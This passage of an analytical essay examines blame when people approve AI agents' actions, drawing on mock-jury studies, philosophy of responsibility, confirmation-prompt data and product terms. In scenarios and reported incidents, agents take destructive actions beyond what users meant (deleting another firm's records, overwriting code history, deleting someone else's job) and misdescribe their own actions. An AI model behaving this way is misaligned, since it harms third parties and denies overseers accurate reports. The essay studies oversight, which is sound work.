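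Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of the individual answers that passed the check. They moved blame to the user or the victim in 71 of those (73 percent) by the first measure, but in 26 of 95 (27 percent) by the second. The second measure leaves out two answers that gave the AI all the fault, because they had no other shares to rescale.

The gap between 73 and 27 percent comes mostly from a disagreement about what the firm owes. The liability rules for employers and for defective products both offer grounds for making the firm take the AI's whole share. But the first measure also counts jurors who only kept everyone's relative shares the same. Another juror, who started with the same numbers as the juror in the table, gave the victim 12 percent, the firm 47 and the user 41, and showed no sign of favouring the firm.

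The 27 percent figure is therefore better evidence of a bias against the people involved, though it includes cases in which only the victim was worse off. The user, the closest equivalent to an approver, received more blame in 16 of the 95 answers, or 17 percent. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two answers. The experiment suggests that some jurors turn the user into a moral crumple zone when they can no longer blame the AI, but most do not.

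The experiment does not test approval, because nobody in the data-loss story saw a confirmation prompt. Jurors could hold the missing prompt against the firm. If the restaurant owner had clicked yes, jurors would have had a new reason to blame him and one less reason to blame the firm, but the experiment does not show how much their answers would have changed.

### Liability thresholds and a proposed rule

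Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would adjust their findings of fault to change who paid. In the last part of the experiment, a control group learned rules under which each payment changes smoothly with the percentage of fault. Other groups learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that bars a victim's compensation at 50 percent or one that makes a firm jointly and severally liable at 51 percent. As jurors entered their percentages, an on-screen calculator showed what each party could owe.

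Few jurors changed the outcome by crossing a threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 answers under these rules, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they increased the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

Nine of the ten threshold crossings helped the victim. One juror lowered the shop owner's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to restore his compensation, while giving almost the same reasons as before. Another raised a firm's fault from 10 to exactly 51 percent after assuming something that was not in the story. Jurors generally explained such changes by talking about the facts and did not acknowledge the threshold.

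The researchers use these results to argue for a narrow change to American law. If a firm and a user were both careless with generative AI and together caused a harm that cannot be divided, joint and several liability should apply. Users usually have less money than firms, so when jurors shift blame to the user, the victim may never collect the user's share of the compensation. Under the proposed rule, the firm would have to cover it. Nguyen and colleagues note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some pollution cases.

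Under this rule, a firm with 1 percent of the fault could end up paying nearly everything, which might tempt jurors to find a firm 1 percent at fault to help a victim. In the experiment, the rule's estimated effect was only 0.6 percentage points, but the plausible range extends to 7.5, so a modest effect remains possible. The researchers accept that the rule could slow down smaller firms, but they think stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm would justify that.

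The proposal would do more for victims than for people who become moral crumple zones. The user would keep the share of fault jurors gave him and would also be jointly and severally liable. It also would not help victims when jurors move the AI's share only to them, as they did in 23 of the 97 answers by the first measure, because a victim's own fault still reduces the compensation.

### From experiments to courts and employers

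Participants in these experiments read a paragraph or two and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, argue with one another and know that their verdict will affect someone. These differences could help the person at the controls. Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants how hard it is to supervise automation, and about 200 of the 250 people they recruited rarely or never drove partially automated cars. In a trial, a defence lawyer could call an expert to explain this difficulty, although the researchers do not know whether that would change anyone's mind.

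Studies of real juries also give reasons for caution. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Best and Donohue (2012) found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half of the fault in states where doing so would bar compensation. Real jurors may pay more attention to such thresholds than the mock jurors did, though other differences between the states could explain the pattern. Hans (2000) found that the jurors she studied held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. That tendency would work against a moral crumple zone when the manufacturer was also a defendant, but it would help a driver less if she faced criminal charges alone, as Vasquez did.

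People may also blame one party most but expect another to pay more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lima and colleagues in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

The experiments are a weaker guide to what employers do, because none of them asked participants to discipline or dismiss anyone. A manager may know the employee's record and understand the system better than a stranger would. But unlike a juror, the manager may share responsibility for the arrangement that failed. The restaurant company chose to give the agent its password, so blaming the employee for the click could help the company avoid questions about that choice.

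Awad's finding is probably the most relevant to that employee. People were most lenient towards a machine when they could see that a human had also made a mistake, and they did not reduce the human's blame in proportion to her smaller part. The employee's click is that kind of mistake. Carro and Lagnado's results give her some hope, because participants blamed the user less when they heard about the developer's failures. How much people blame her may therefore depend on whether anyone tells them about such failures.

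## When is a person who approved an action responsible for it?

Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whom they ought to blame. The moral case against blaming approvers runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she could know what mattered, could prevent the outcome, and had a fair opportunity to do so.
2. Many approvers lack one or more of these.
3. The people who designed the system and set the working conditions often had all of them.
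4. The main blame should therefore not rest on the approver.

The first premise is a moral principle. The second and third are factual claims that may be true of some approvals but not others, so the conclusion has to be judged case by case.

### Knowledge, control and fair opportunity

Philosophers generally accept the control and knowledge conditions that Porter and colleagues use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a case much like clicking "yes". John presses a wall button in a fitness centre, which starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what could result, and that he could have done something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was unaware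 of the first three.

Philosophers disagree about how much awareness responsibility requires. Some require a conscious thought at the moment of acting. Others reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though he never thought of the allergy. Philosophers also disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the harm. On the looser view, John only has to realise that someone might get hurt. This view makes it easier to blame both the restaurant employee, if she realised that the command might destroy something important but didn't know about the shop, and the developer, if it expected hurried users to approve destructive commands but had never heard of the restaurant.

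The idea of a fair opportunity comes from Hart. As Nayfeld explains in *Criminal Responsibility*, Hart held that the law may punish only people who broke it, had certain capacities, and had a fair opportunity to obey. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, describes these capacities as the abilities to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour.

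Hart's rule is about punishment. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, apply the same idea to blame, which they say typically involves both censure and some kind of sanction. They criticize moral philosophers for concentrating on a person's capacities and neglecting her situation. For approvers, the situation is often the main problem. An employee may be able to understand what a deletion is but have no time to notice that she is approving one.

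### Who could know and prevent

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) support the second premise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that an approver must judge each action as an expert would, foresee unintended effects, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. They add that current interfaces do not support this much mental work. Agents produce material faster than people can review it and sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan.

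This position paper relies partly on users' own reports, so it gives good reason to think the problem is common but does not establish how common. An employer could measure it among its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test that gives reviewers proposals with serious errors and blocks those proposals from taking effect. If most reviewers catch the errors, the second premise is false in that workplace. If they approve nearly everything, the agent is more autonomous than the employer claims in its policy.

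The third premise rests on the choices developers and deployers make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects developers to build mechanisms that make an agent pause, and deployers to match the oversight to each action's risk and reversibility. Both can make these decisions in advance, with no approval request pending, and can test them.

Excusing the employee does not always mean that the company or the developer is guilty. A small restaurant company may understand the agent no better than its employee does, and a developer cannot know what is on every customer's server. If neither could reasonably have foreseen the loss, the case may be a responsibility gap, or simply an accident.

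### Five versions of one deletion

In each version below, the agent deletes the electronics shop's records and the loss is the same.

| Version | What happens | Condition most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | The box states plainly that the command will permanently delete the shop's orders, and the employee has all afternoon to answer | None |
| Misleading summary | The box offers to "clear temporary files" | Knowledge |
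| Hundredth prompt | The plain warning appears after 99 harmless prompts in identical boxes | Knowledge |
| Quota | The plain warning appears, but the employer demands 1,800 answers an hour, or one every two seconds | Fair opportunity |
| Automatic approval | No box appears, because the employee earlier let the agent act without asking | Ability to prevent the deletion at the time |

The argument does not protect her if she saw the exact command, because she knew what would happen, could have phoned the shop, and could have saved the records by clicking no.

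The misleading summary led her to approve a deletion she thought was a clean-up, which puts her in the same position as John when he thinks he is pressing a light switch. The developer had the better chance to prevent this, for example by having ordinary software list the affected files instead of relying on the agent's description. The developer deserves blame if it knew, or should have known, that such descriptions were unreliable. She would also deserve some blame if the correct file list was just below the summary, or if she had already caught the agent giving false descriptions.

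The hundredth prompt is the hardest case. Nobody hurried her, and the warning was readable. If blame requires conscious awareness, she has an excuse, but if the ability to become aware is enough, she is like the babysitter. According to Greenberg's *What does it say about me*, Hart based responsibility for negligence on a person's mental capacity to do what the law requires. On that view, her responsibility depends on whether she could still read carefully after 99 boxes that did not matter. Mitchell and colleagues report that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual thinking to slow deliberation mid-task. If most of her colleagues missed the same warning in a test, she would deserve little blame. She would deserve more if the box had been red and all the others grey. In either case, whoever made the agent ask 99 pointless questions made her mistake more likely.

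The employee could have refused every command, worked too slowly to meet the quota or complained, but any of these might have lost her the job. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a philosophers' example in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The paper cites the view that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. A quota is much milder pressure, and an employee who understood the warning and clicked yes to earn a bonus would deserve blame. Otherwise, the case for blaming the employer is much stronger than the case for blaming the employee, because the employer knew how many answers it demanded and could work out how much time that left for each one.

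If a person turned on automatic approval and the agent then deleted another firm's only copy of its orders, she could not have stopped the deletion, and a message afterwards would not have helped. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. She can therefore be blamed only for turning the setting on. That decision may have been sensible, and the Singapore Consensus accepts looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. It would have been reckless if she knew that the agent could erase the firm's only copy.

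### Consent and earlier choices

An employee who agrees to clear temporary files has not agreed to delete a shop's orders, and she cannot consent to that loss on the shop's behalf. Her consent is therefore not a good defense of the developer. Whether her click or the terms of use count as legal consent is a separate question.

The case for blaming an employee is stronger when she knows that she does not understand the command she is approving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. The employee has likewise chosen to rely on something she cannot judge. It is fair to criticize her for this if she had reason to think the matter was important and could have asked someone who understood the command. If the agent was the only technical help her employer provided, she could only trust it or leave the website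 broken.

Critics can also consider a person's earlier choices. Philosophers use "tracing" for the idea that a person may be responsible for something she could not control at the time, because she was responsible for getting into that position. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash but chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Tracing can also apply to ignorance. If John believed the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, we might blame him for that. We might similarly blame an employee who skipped the training that explained automatic approval.

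Tracing blame to an earlier choice can start a regress. If John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew what that could lead to, and he didn't know, we may have to trace his ignorance to a still earlier choice for which he is to blame, and so on. Some philosophers conclude that people are blameworthy much less often than we think. Others deny that a person must be fully aware at every step. It seems enough that the earlier choice created a risk the person could reasonably have foreseen, which is often true of switching on automatic approval and seldom true of accepting an office job.

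Tracing can also place responsibility on other people. A driver who crashes because someone drugged his tea is not responsible for being unfit to drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots must check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do their duty, but that they depend on engineers and inspectors to make this possible. They conclude that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. Tracing therefore counts against the user who carelessly switched on automatic approval, but in the misleading-summary version it usually places responsibility on the developer.

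### Professional duties

Some people accept the job of catching other people's mistakes. Kroll and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take. A nurse who now has to check the chatbot's advice takes the blame for missing the error. They think this shifts responsibility away from the chatbot's provider. But patients rely on nurses to catch errors, and patients would be worse off if nurses could excuse themselves by blaming the software.

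*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on the view that such duties come with a position in society, whether or not there is a contract. That seems right, but the nurse's duty to look for the mistake doesn't show that she could have found it in the time she had.

Professional duties matter most before the work begins. Baum and colleagues hold that if genuine oversight of a system cannot be made possible, the person responsible for overseeing it should defer its use. A nurse who can see that two seconds are too short to check each prescription should refuse to sign. If she accepts the quota without protest, she deserves more blame than the restaurant employee, because she knows from her training what is at stake and her profession may support her refusal.

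### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

Two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues write that responsibility is "not a pie", so blaming the developer need not reduce the approver's blame. If the employee ignored a plain warning, she is no less guilty because the developer was careless too.

The argument against blaming approvers survives this objection as long as it does not subtract other people's blame from the approver's. The employee under the quota deserves less blame because she had two seconds to answer, and that would be true even if someone had set the quota by an innocent mistake. The "main blame" then belongs to whoever failed most seriously, not to whoever holds the largest share of a fixed total. Compensation is different, because a court dividing a loss of $100,000 is dividing a fixed sum.

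People are inconsistent about whether blaming one party more means blaming another less. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the participants who felt less responsible did not rate the AI or its developer as more responsible. But Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a user less when the story added a careless developer. If responsibility is not a fixed sum, blaming the user less was justified only if the developer's carelessness affected what the user could know or do.

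### Blame as a deterrent

Approvers who expect blame may review actions more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to want careful review. They warn of a feedback loop in which training on people's responses to agents reinforces poor oversight. A careless approval could therefore make later agents worse.

But the threat of blame works only on someone who is able to be more careful. It may lead the employee to read the exact command or think before she switches on automatic approval. It cannot give her more than the two seconds the quota allows, so she might instead refuse everything or hide her mistakes. Her employer would also have less reason to relax the quota if it expected her to take the blame.

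A supporter of deterrence could accept all this and still favour punishing a few blameless approvers if it made the rest more careful. Hart's rule forbids that, and Nayfeld explains that Hart based the rule on liberty and justice, not utility. This won't persuade someone who cares only about consequences, but they would still have to show that blaming approvers prevents more harm than changing the prompts or the quota.

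### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners demanded that humans remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them, but nobody had defined the phrase precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence is not enough, for instance if her task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". To define meaningful human control, they propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

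Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow fails this requirement. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An approver who clicks yes every time has the same weakness. Her answers are right whenever the agent is right, so her record can look excellent until the agent proposes something terrible.

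Their tracing condition extends the idea behind the drunk-driver example to everyone who designs or uses a system. At least one of them must understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects. The condition is not met if one person understands only the first and another only the second. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split can occur when users approve automated actions. A developer's engineers may know that summaries are unreliable and expect users to check them, while users expect to be held responsible for what they approve but trust the summaries.

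The case of the exact command meets both conditions. The employee understood the deletion and knew she would have to answer for it, and any concern she had for the shop could have led her to stop the agent. The case of the misleading summary fails the tracking condition, because her concern for the shop could not affect a decision she did not know she was making. It meets the tracing condition only if somebody at the developer or the restaurant company understood the danger and accepted responsibility for it. In the cases of the hundredth prompt and the quota, the approval step did not track her reasons if she would have clicked yes whether the box proposed the deletion or something harmless. An employer that understood the effects of its quota could still meet the tracing condition, which would make the employer responsible.

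Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a human decision just before each action, so automatic approval does not necessarily fail their test. They also accept changes to the surroundings as a means of control, such as separate lanes that keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. An agent whose account could not open the shop's files might be under better control without any approval prompts than the employee's agent was with one.

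The theory is a limited guide to blame, because a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. For example, the restaurant company might have wanted disk space and not cared what happened to the shop. The theory also leaves open whose reasons matter and how reliably a system must respond to them. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that designers still lacked a description of general system properties that would put the two conditions into practice in different settings.

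### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues note that an agent may take dozens of actions an hour. Having a person approve each one defeats the purpose of delegating, but a later review of the overall pattern may come too late to prevent harm. They propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent acts. The terms cover the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it when the rules don't cover a situation, and when it must stop and ask. The person later inspects what the agent did and revises the terms.

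Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, it turns away mostly students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. A confirmation prompt for each refusal would probably not have revealed this pattern, but reviewing the whole week could. The research leader could then tell the agent to give students priority.

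When harm occurs, the person who set the terms must explain and justify them, even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability and, like Porter and colleagues, separate owing an explanation from deserving blame. Critics of such views argue that a person cannot be answerable for a harm she had no chance to foresee at the time. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm.

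That reply makes it important to identify the right person. An employee who only responds to approval prompts, and has no say in the agent's permissions, may not have had the earlier chance either. Making her answerable anyway could still turn her into a moral crumple zone, since an employer's demand for an explanation can feel much like blame. Whoever decided what the agent could access is the stronger candidate.

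Baum and colleagues apply their account only to a single person overseeing agents, not to institutions or shared oversight. Applying it to the restaurant company goes further than they do, but it suggests where to look for responsibility in each version. When the prompt showed the exact command, the agent had stopped and asked as it should, so the employee has to justify her answer. With the misleading summary, responsibility seems to lie with the developer, because its system kept her from seeing what the agent was about to do. The hundredth prompt suggests that the rules about when to ask were badly chosen, and whoever wrote them must explain them. With the quota, the employer is answerable because it denied her the time and attention that Baum and colleagues treat as non-negotiable.

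Their account is most useful for automatic approval, because it distinguishes cases that look alike from the outside. If the employee let the agent do anything on the server without thinking about the shop's files, she failed to set proper terms and may deserve blame. If she had forbidden it to touch those files and it deleted them anyway, the developer must answer for an agent that did not follow its instructions. If she had set sensible limits and the loss came from something nobody could reasonably have expected, she owes the shop an explanation but does not deserve blame.

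Baum and colleagues admit that written terms and regular inspections can become a ritual that creates only an illusion of control. They also think current agents probably do not meet the technical requirements of their account, and conclude that organisations should defer high-risk uses until agents do.

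## Confirmation prompts: safety control or transfer of liability?

The restaurant employee could have saved the shop's records by clicking "no" when prompted to confirm the command. She clicked "yes", and the system logged her name beside the command. A confirmation prompt can therefore make harm less likely, but it can also shift the blame for any remaining harm to the person who answered. The size of each effect depends on how people answer the prompt and who can use the log afterwards.

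### What a prompt can do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved in an algorithm's decisions. The person might correct mistakes, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or connect the system to its users. Other reasons have less to do with the quality of the decision. The person might be there to take the liability, to show that somebody has done something about the risk, to slow the system down, or to keep a job. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which of these they want, so nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked.

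The complaint applies equally to an on-screen confirmation prompt. The most important things a prompt can do are stop a wrong action, supply the user's intent, slow the agent down, and create a record that someone agreed.

The obvious reason for a confirmation prompt is to stop wrong actions, and human review sometimes does stop them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues describe a later audit which found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44 percent error rate is still a terrible basis for taking someone's wages. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the reviewers caught many false accusations.

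A prompt can also give the agent information it cannot get any other way. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, what it must not do for profit, or when it should ask for the user's consent. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Clarifying an instruction is a more modest task for the user, and it may need no technical skill. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's records in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A prompt showing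 the job's name and owner would have let the user correct the mistake in seconds.

Some prompts are useful simply because they slow a system down. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. An approver who clicks every two seconds without reading still limits an agent to 1,800 actions an hour, which might give someone else time to notice a mass deletion. But a timer could slow the agent just as much without making anyone answerable for the result.

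Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over many tasks and redesign it. Besides helping to assign blame, a log of the commands that users refused could help a developer find out what its agent gets wrong. But Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the people whom the law keeps involved are there mainly to show that something has been done, whether or not it has. They also describe a more cynical use, in which the person is there to be the "fall guy" for an organisation or a developer.

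A record of someone's choice can be accurate and still mislead. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had chosen to run an unreliable new navigation system in manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. A log would have shown his choice but not his misunderstanding. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

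### How oversight can legitimise a faulty system

A confirmation prompt may do harm even if it catches a few errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly lack the ability these policies assume. An agency can answer critics of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks each result. This gives people a false sense of security, and if the official misses an error, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official.

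The restaurant company could have made the same mistake. Suppose a manager worried about giving the agent the server's password but agreed because an employee would have to approve every command. Without the confirmation box, the manager might have limited the agent to the restaurant's own files. In that case the box made the loss more likely, even though it gave the employee a chance to prevent it.

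Crootof and colleagues describe the underlying error as assuming that a person and a machine will combine their strengths. Adding a person changes the whole system and creates new tasks, some of which people do badly, such as staying vigilant. Kroll and colleagues identify a similar hazard in organisations that continue safety procedures for their own sake after the procedures have stopped reducing risk.

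Green's argument depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. If an agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, removing the official would only remove a check, and Michigan's experience suggests that having no check could be much worse. The argument also concerns governments, whose decisions people usually cannot avoid. A programmer who chooses an agent for her own work can stop using it, though an employee whose company chose it may not be able to.

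He proposes making institutions responsible for oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human checks work, and the public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

### How Claude Code users answer prompts

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described as "a safe default". Users approved 93 percent of these prompts according to the company's account of how it built auto mode, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026.

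A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If only one prompt in 5,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.98 percent. Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. That suggests they consider some requests carefully, but they may also find more to improve in a plan than in a single routine command. A test with planted errors, like the one described for financial services, is a better way to find out whether people approve carelessly.

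Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command at a confirmation prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 people to do coding tasks, and partway through it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the prompt did no damage. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

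The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which another AI model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only six that it missed, so for commands like these, requiring their approval added almost nothing to the automated check.

People working for a research vendor may be less careful than someone whose own files are at risk. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtler mistake would have been harder to spot. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change that lets its agents work longer without interruption, so independent researchers should repeat the test. Still, even if the true figure were double the estimated 13.6 percent, people would have approved most of the dangerous commands.

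Evidence from real work points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

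In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that replacing careful manual approval with this check is "arguably a regression". But how the two compare in practice depends on whether users read each prompt, and Anthropic reported that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

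### A year of prompts

A confirmation prompt can look like a safeguard while mostly producing evidence. In a hypothetical case, an approver answers 120 prompts a day for 250 working days, or 30,000 a year. If one in 5,000 would cause harm, she receives six harmful requests a year.

If she spends 30 seconds on each prompt, she needs an hour a day and catches 80 percent of the harmful requests. If she spends two seconds, she needs four minutes and catches 10 percent. In the table's third arrangement, software selects six of the 120 daily actions for her to review. Over the year, the selected actions include five of the six harmful requests, and she catches 80 percent of those five.

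| Arrangement | Time per day | Harmful actions stopped per year | Harmful actions approved per year | Harmful actions with no prompt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, 30 seconds each | 1 hour | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Every prompt, 2 seconds each | 4 minutes | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Six selected prompts, 30 seconds each | 3 minutes | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When she clicks through quickly, 5.4 harmful actions a year go ahead with her approval on record. A manager who saw only the log would find a complete set of approvals in either of the first two arrangements, because the log does not show whether she read anything.

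The 10 percent figure is close to what Anthropic's testers achieved. If their early rate of 17 percent applied to the first 50 prompts of the day and the later rate of 5 percent applied to the other 70, the average would be 10 percent. The 80 percent figure for careful reading has no such support. An approver who cannot understand the commands might catch very few of the bad ones, whether they spend 30 seconds or ten minutes on each.

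Careful review also costs money. If the approver's time costs her employer $30 an hour, the extra 56 minutes a day cost $7,000 a year and prevent 4.2 harmful actions. If each action would cause $5,000 in damage, the review prevents $21,000 in damage and is worthwhile. But the damage may fall on someone else, as it did on the electronics shop. An employer that expected to pay only a quarter of it would save $5,250 by spending $7,000, so it would have a financial reason to accept quick clicks. Anything that reduces the employer's share of the loss, including a log that can be used to blame somebody else, weakens its reason to pay for careful review.

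The selective arrangement avoids much of this conflict. It takes less time than quick clicking and leaves two harmful actions a year instead of 5.4. But it depends on software that can identify dangerous actions. Anthropic's figures suggest this is possible, since its check caught 83 percent of the 52 excessive actions and blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary ones. However, 52 is a small sample, and the company's own employees generated the ordinary actions. One harmful action in the example also goes ahead without anyone's approval, so the employer could not blame the approver for it.

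### What the product terms assign to users

Anthropic's consumer terms state, "You are responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions." "Actions" include an agent using software, processing data and interacting with other systems on the user's behalf. In its terms for businesses that build on its models, Anthropic warns that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended," as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Together, these terms make customers responsible for actions that Anthropic warns may not be what they wanted.

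OpenAI's *Service Terms* also require anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT to ensure that any outside service it uses complies with OpenAI's developer terms. According to ConductAtlas, the May 2026 version also made users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". That phrase fits a message the user sends herself better than one her agent sends without her seeing it.

Another change appears to deal with agents more directly. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* summarises an update about autonomous agents called Dots. Users must give them clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what they do, and are liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf. OpenAI's own wording may be narrower than this summary.

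These terms apply whether or not the user clicked "yes" on a particular action. Between the user and the developer, they shift responsibility to the user on paper before the first prompt appears, though a court might not enforce them. The prompt adds evidence about one decision, such as when the user agreed and perhaps what she saw. That evidence could matter more to someone who never accepted the terms, such as the shop's owner, who wants to know who was careless.

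Developers' terms already try to make users responsible, which weakens the theory that developers add prompts mainly for that purpose. Removing the prompts also doesn't necessarily return any responsibility to the developer. If auto mode lets a harmful command through, the words "all Actions" in the terms still cover it, even though the user had no chance to refuse it.

### Signed mandates for payments

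Payments need better evidence than a log entry, because the seller and the bank must decide whether to trust an order that no person typed. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, with partners including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed records of the user's instructions. Signing requires a secret key that only the user should control, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the record.

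In the original design, a user who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a price limit. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

A signed record can protect a user as well as make her responsible. Suppose the restaurant's manager signs an intent mandate for up to 20 cases of tomatoes at no more than $30 each, and the agent orders 200 cases at $30. The mandate is strong evidence that she authorised at most $600 of the $6,000 order. If the agent instead buys 20 cases at $30 when another supplier was charging $18, the mandate counts against her, because the order met her conditions.

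A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the terms, but not that the manager read or understood them. If she signs a hundred carts a day, she may check them no more carefully than the testers checked commands. A vague mandate to "buy whatever the kitchen needs" would authorise almost anything.

The mandate's record of what the user agreed to would also be useful for other kinds of prompt. A log entry with only the employee's name and a command might make her look careless. If the entry also included the sentence on her screen, and that sentence was "clear temporary files", it would show that she had agreed to something other than that command. Developers could store this information without new payment technology.

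### Why some decisions still need the user

The mistakes of the automated check that outperformed Anthropic's testers are some of the best evidence for asking people. Anthropic examined the actions the check had missed and found that in most cases it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Asking the user could have settled what they meant, which better knowledge of computer commands would not have done.

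Confirmation prompts also have some value when the approver is hasty. In the worked example, quick clicking takes about 17 hours a year, which costs $500 at $30 an hour. It prevents 0.6 harmful actions a year, or $3,000 in damage at $5,000 each. A company with no other safeguard would therefore lose money by removing the prompts. The stronger objection is that hasty approval may discourage the company from adopting something better, such as backups or an account with access to fewer files.

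If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users rejected plans far more often than single commands, so asking them to approve the plan may be a better use of their attention.

A prompt can be both a good safety control and a record of responsibility. An approver may read more carefully if she knows her answer will be recorded. But Crootof and colleagues warn that even someone who is legitimately responsible can shield the people who designed or bought the system. A prompt can therefore be fair to the approver and still let others avoid questions about their own decisions.

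### Tests for telling the two functions apart

A firm's description of a confirmation prompt is weak evidence of what the prompt does, because no firm says it uses prompts to shift blame to customers. Five questions about the prompt's design and use are more informative.

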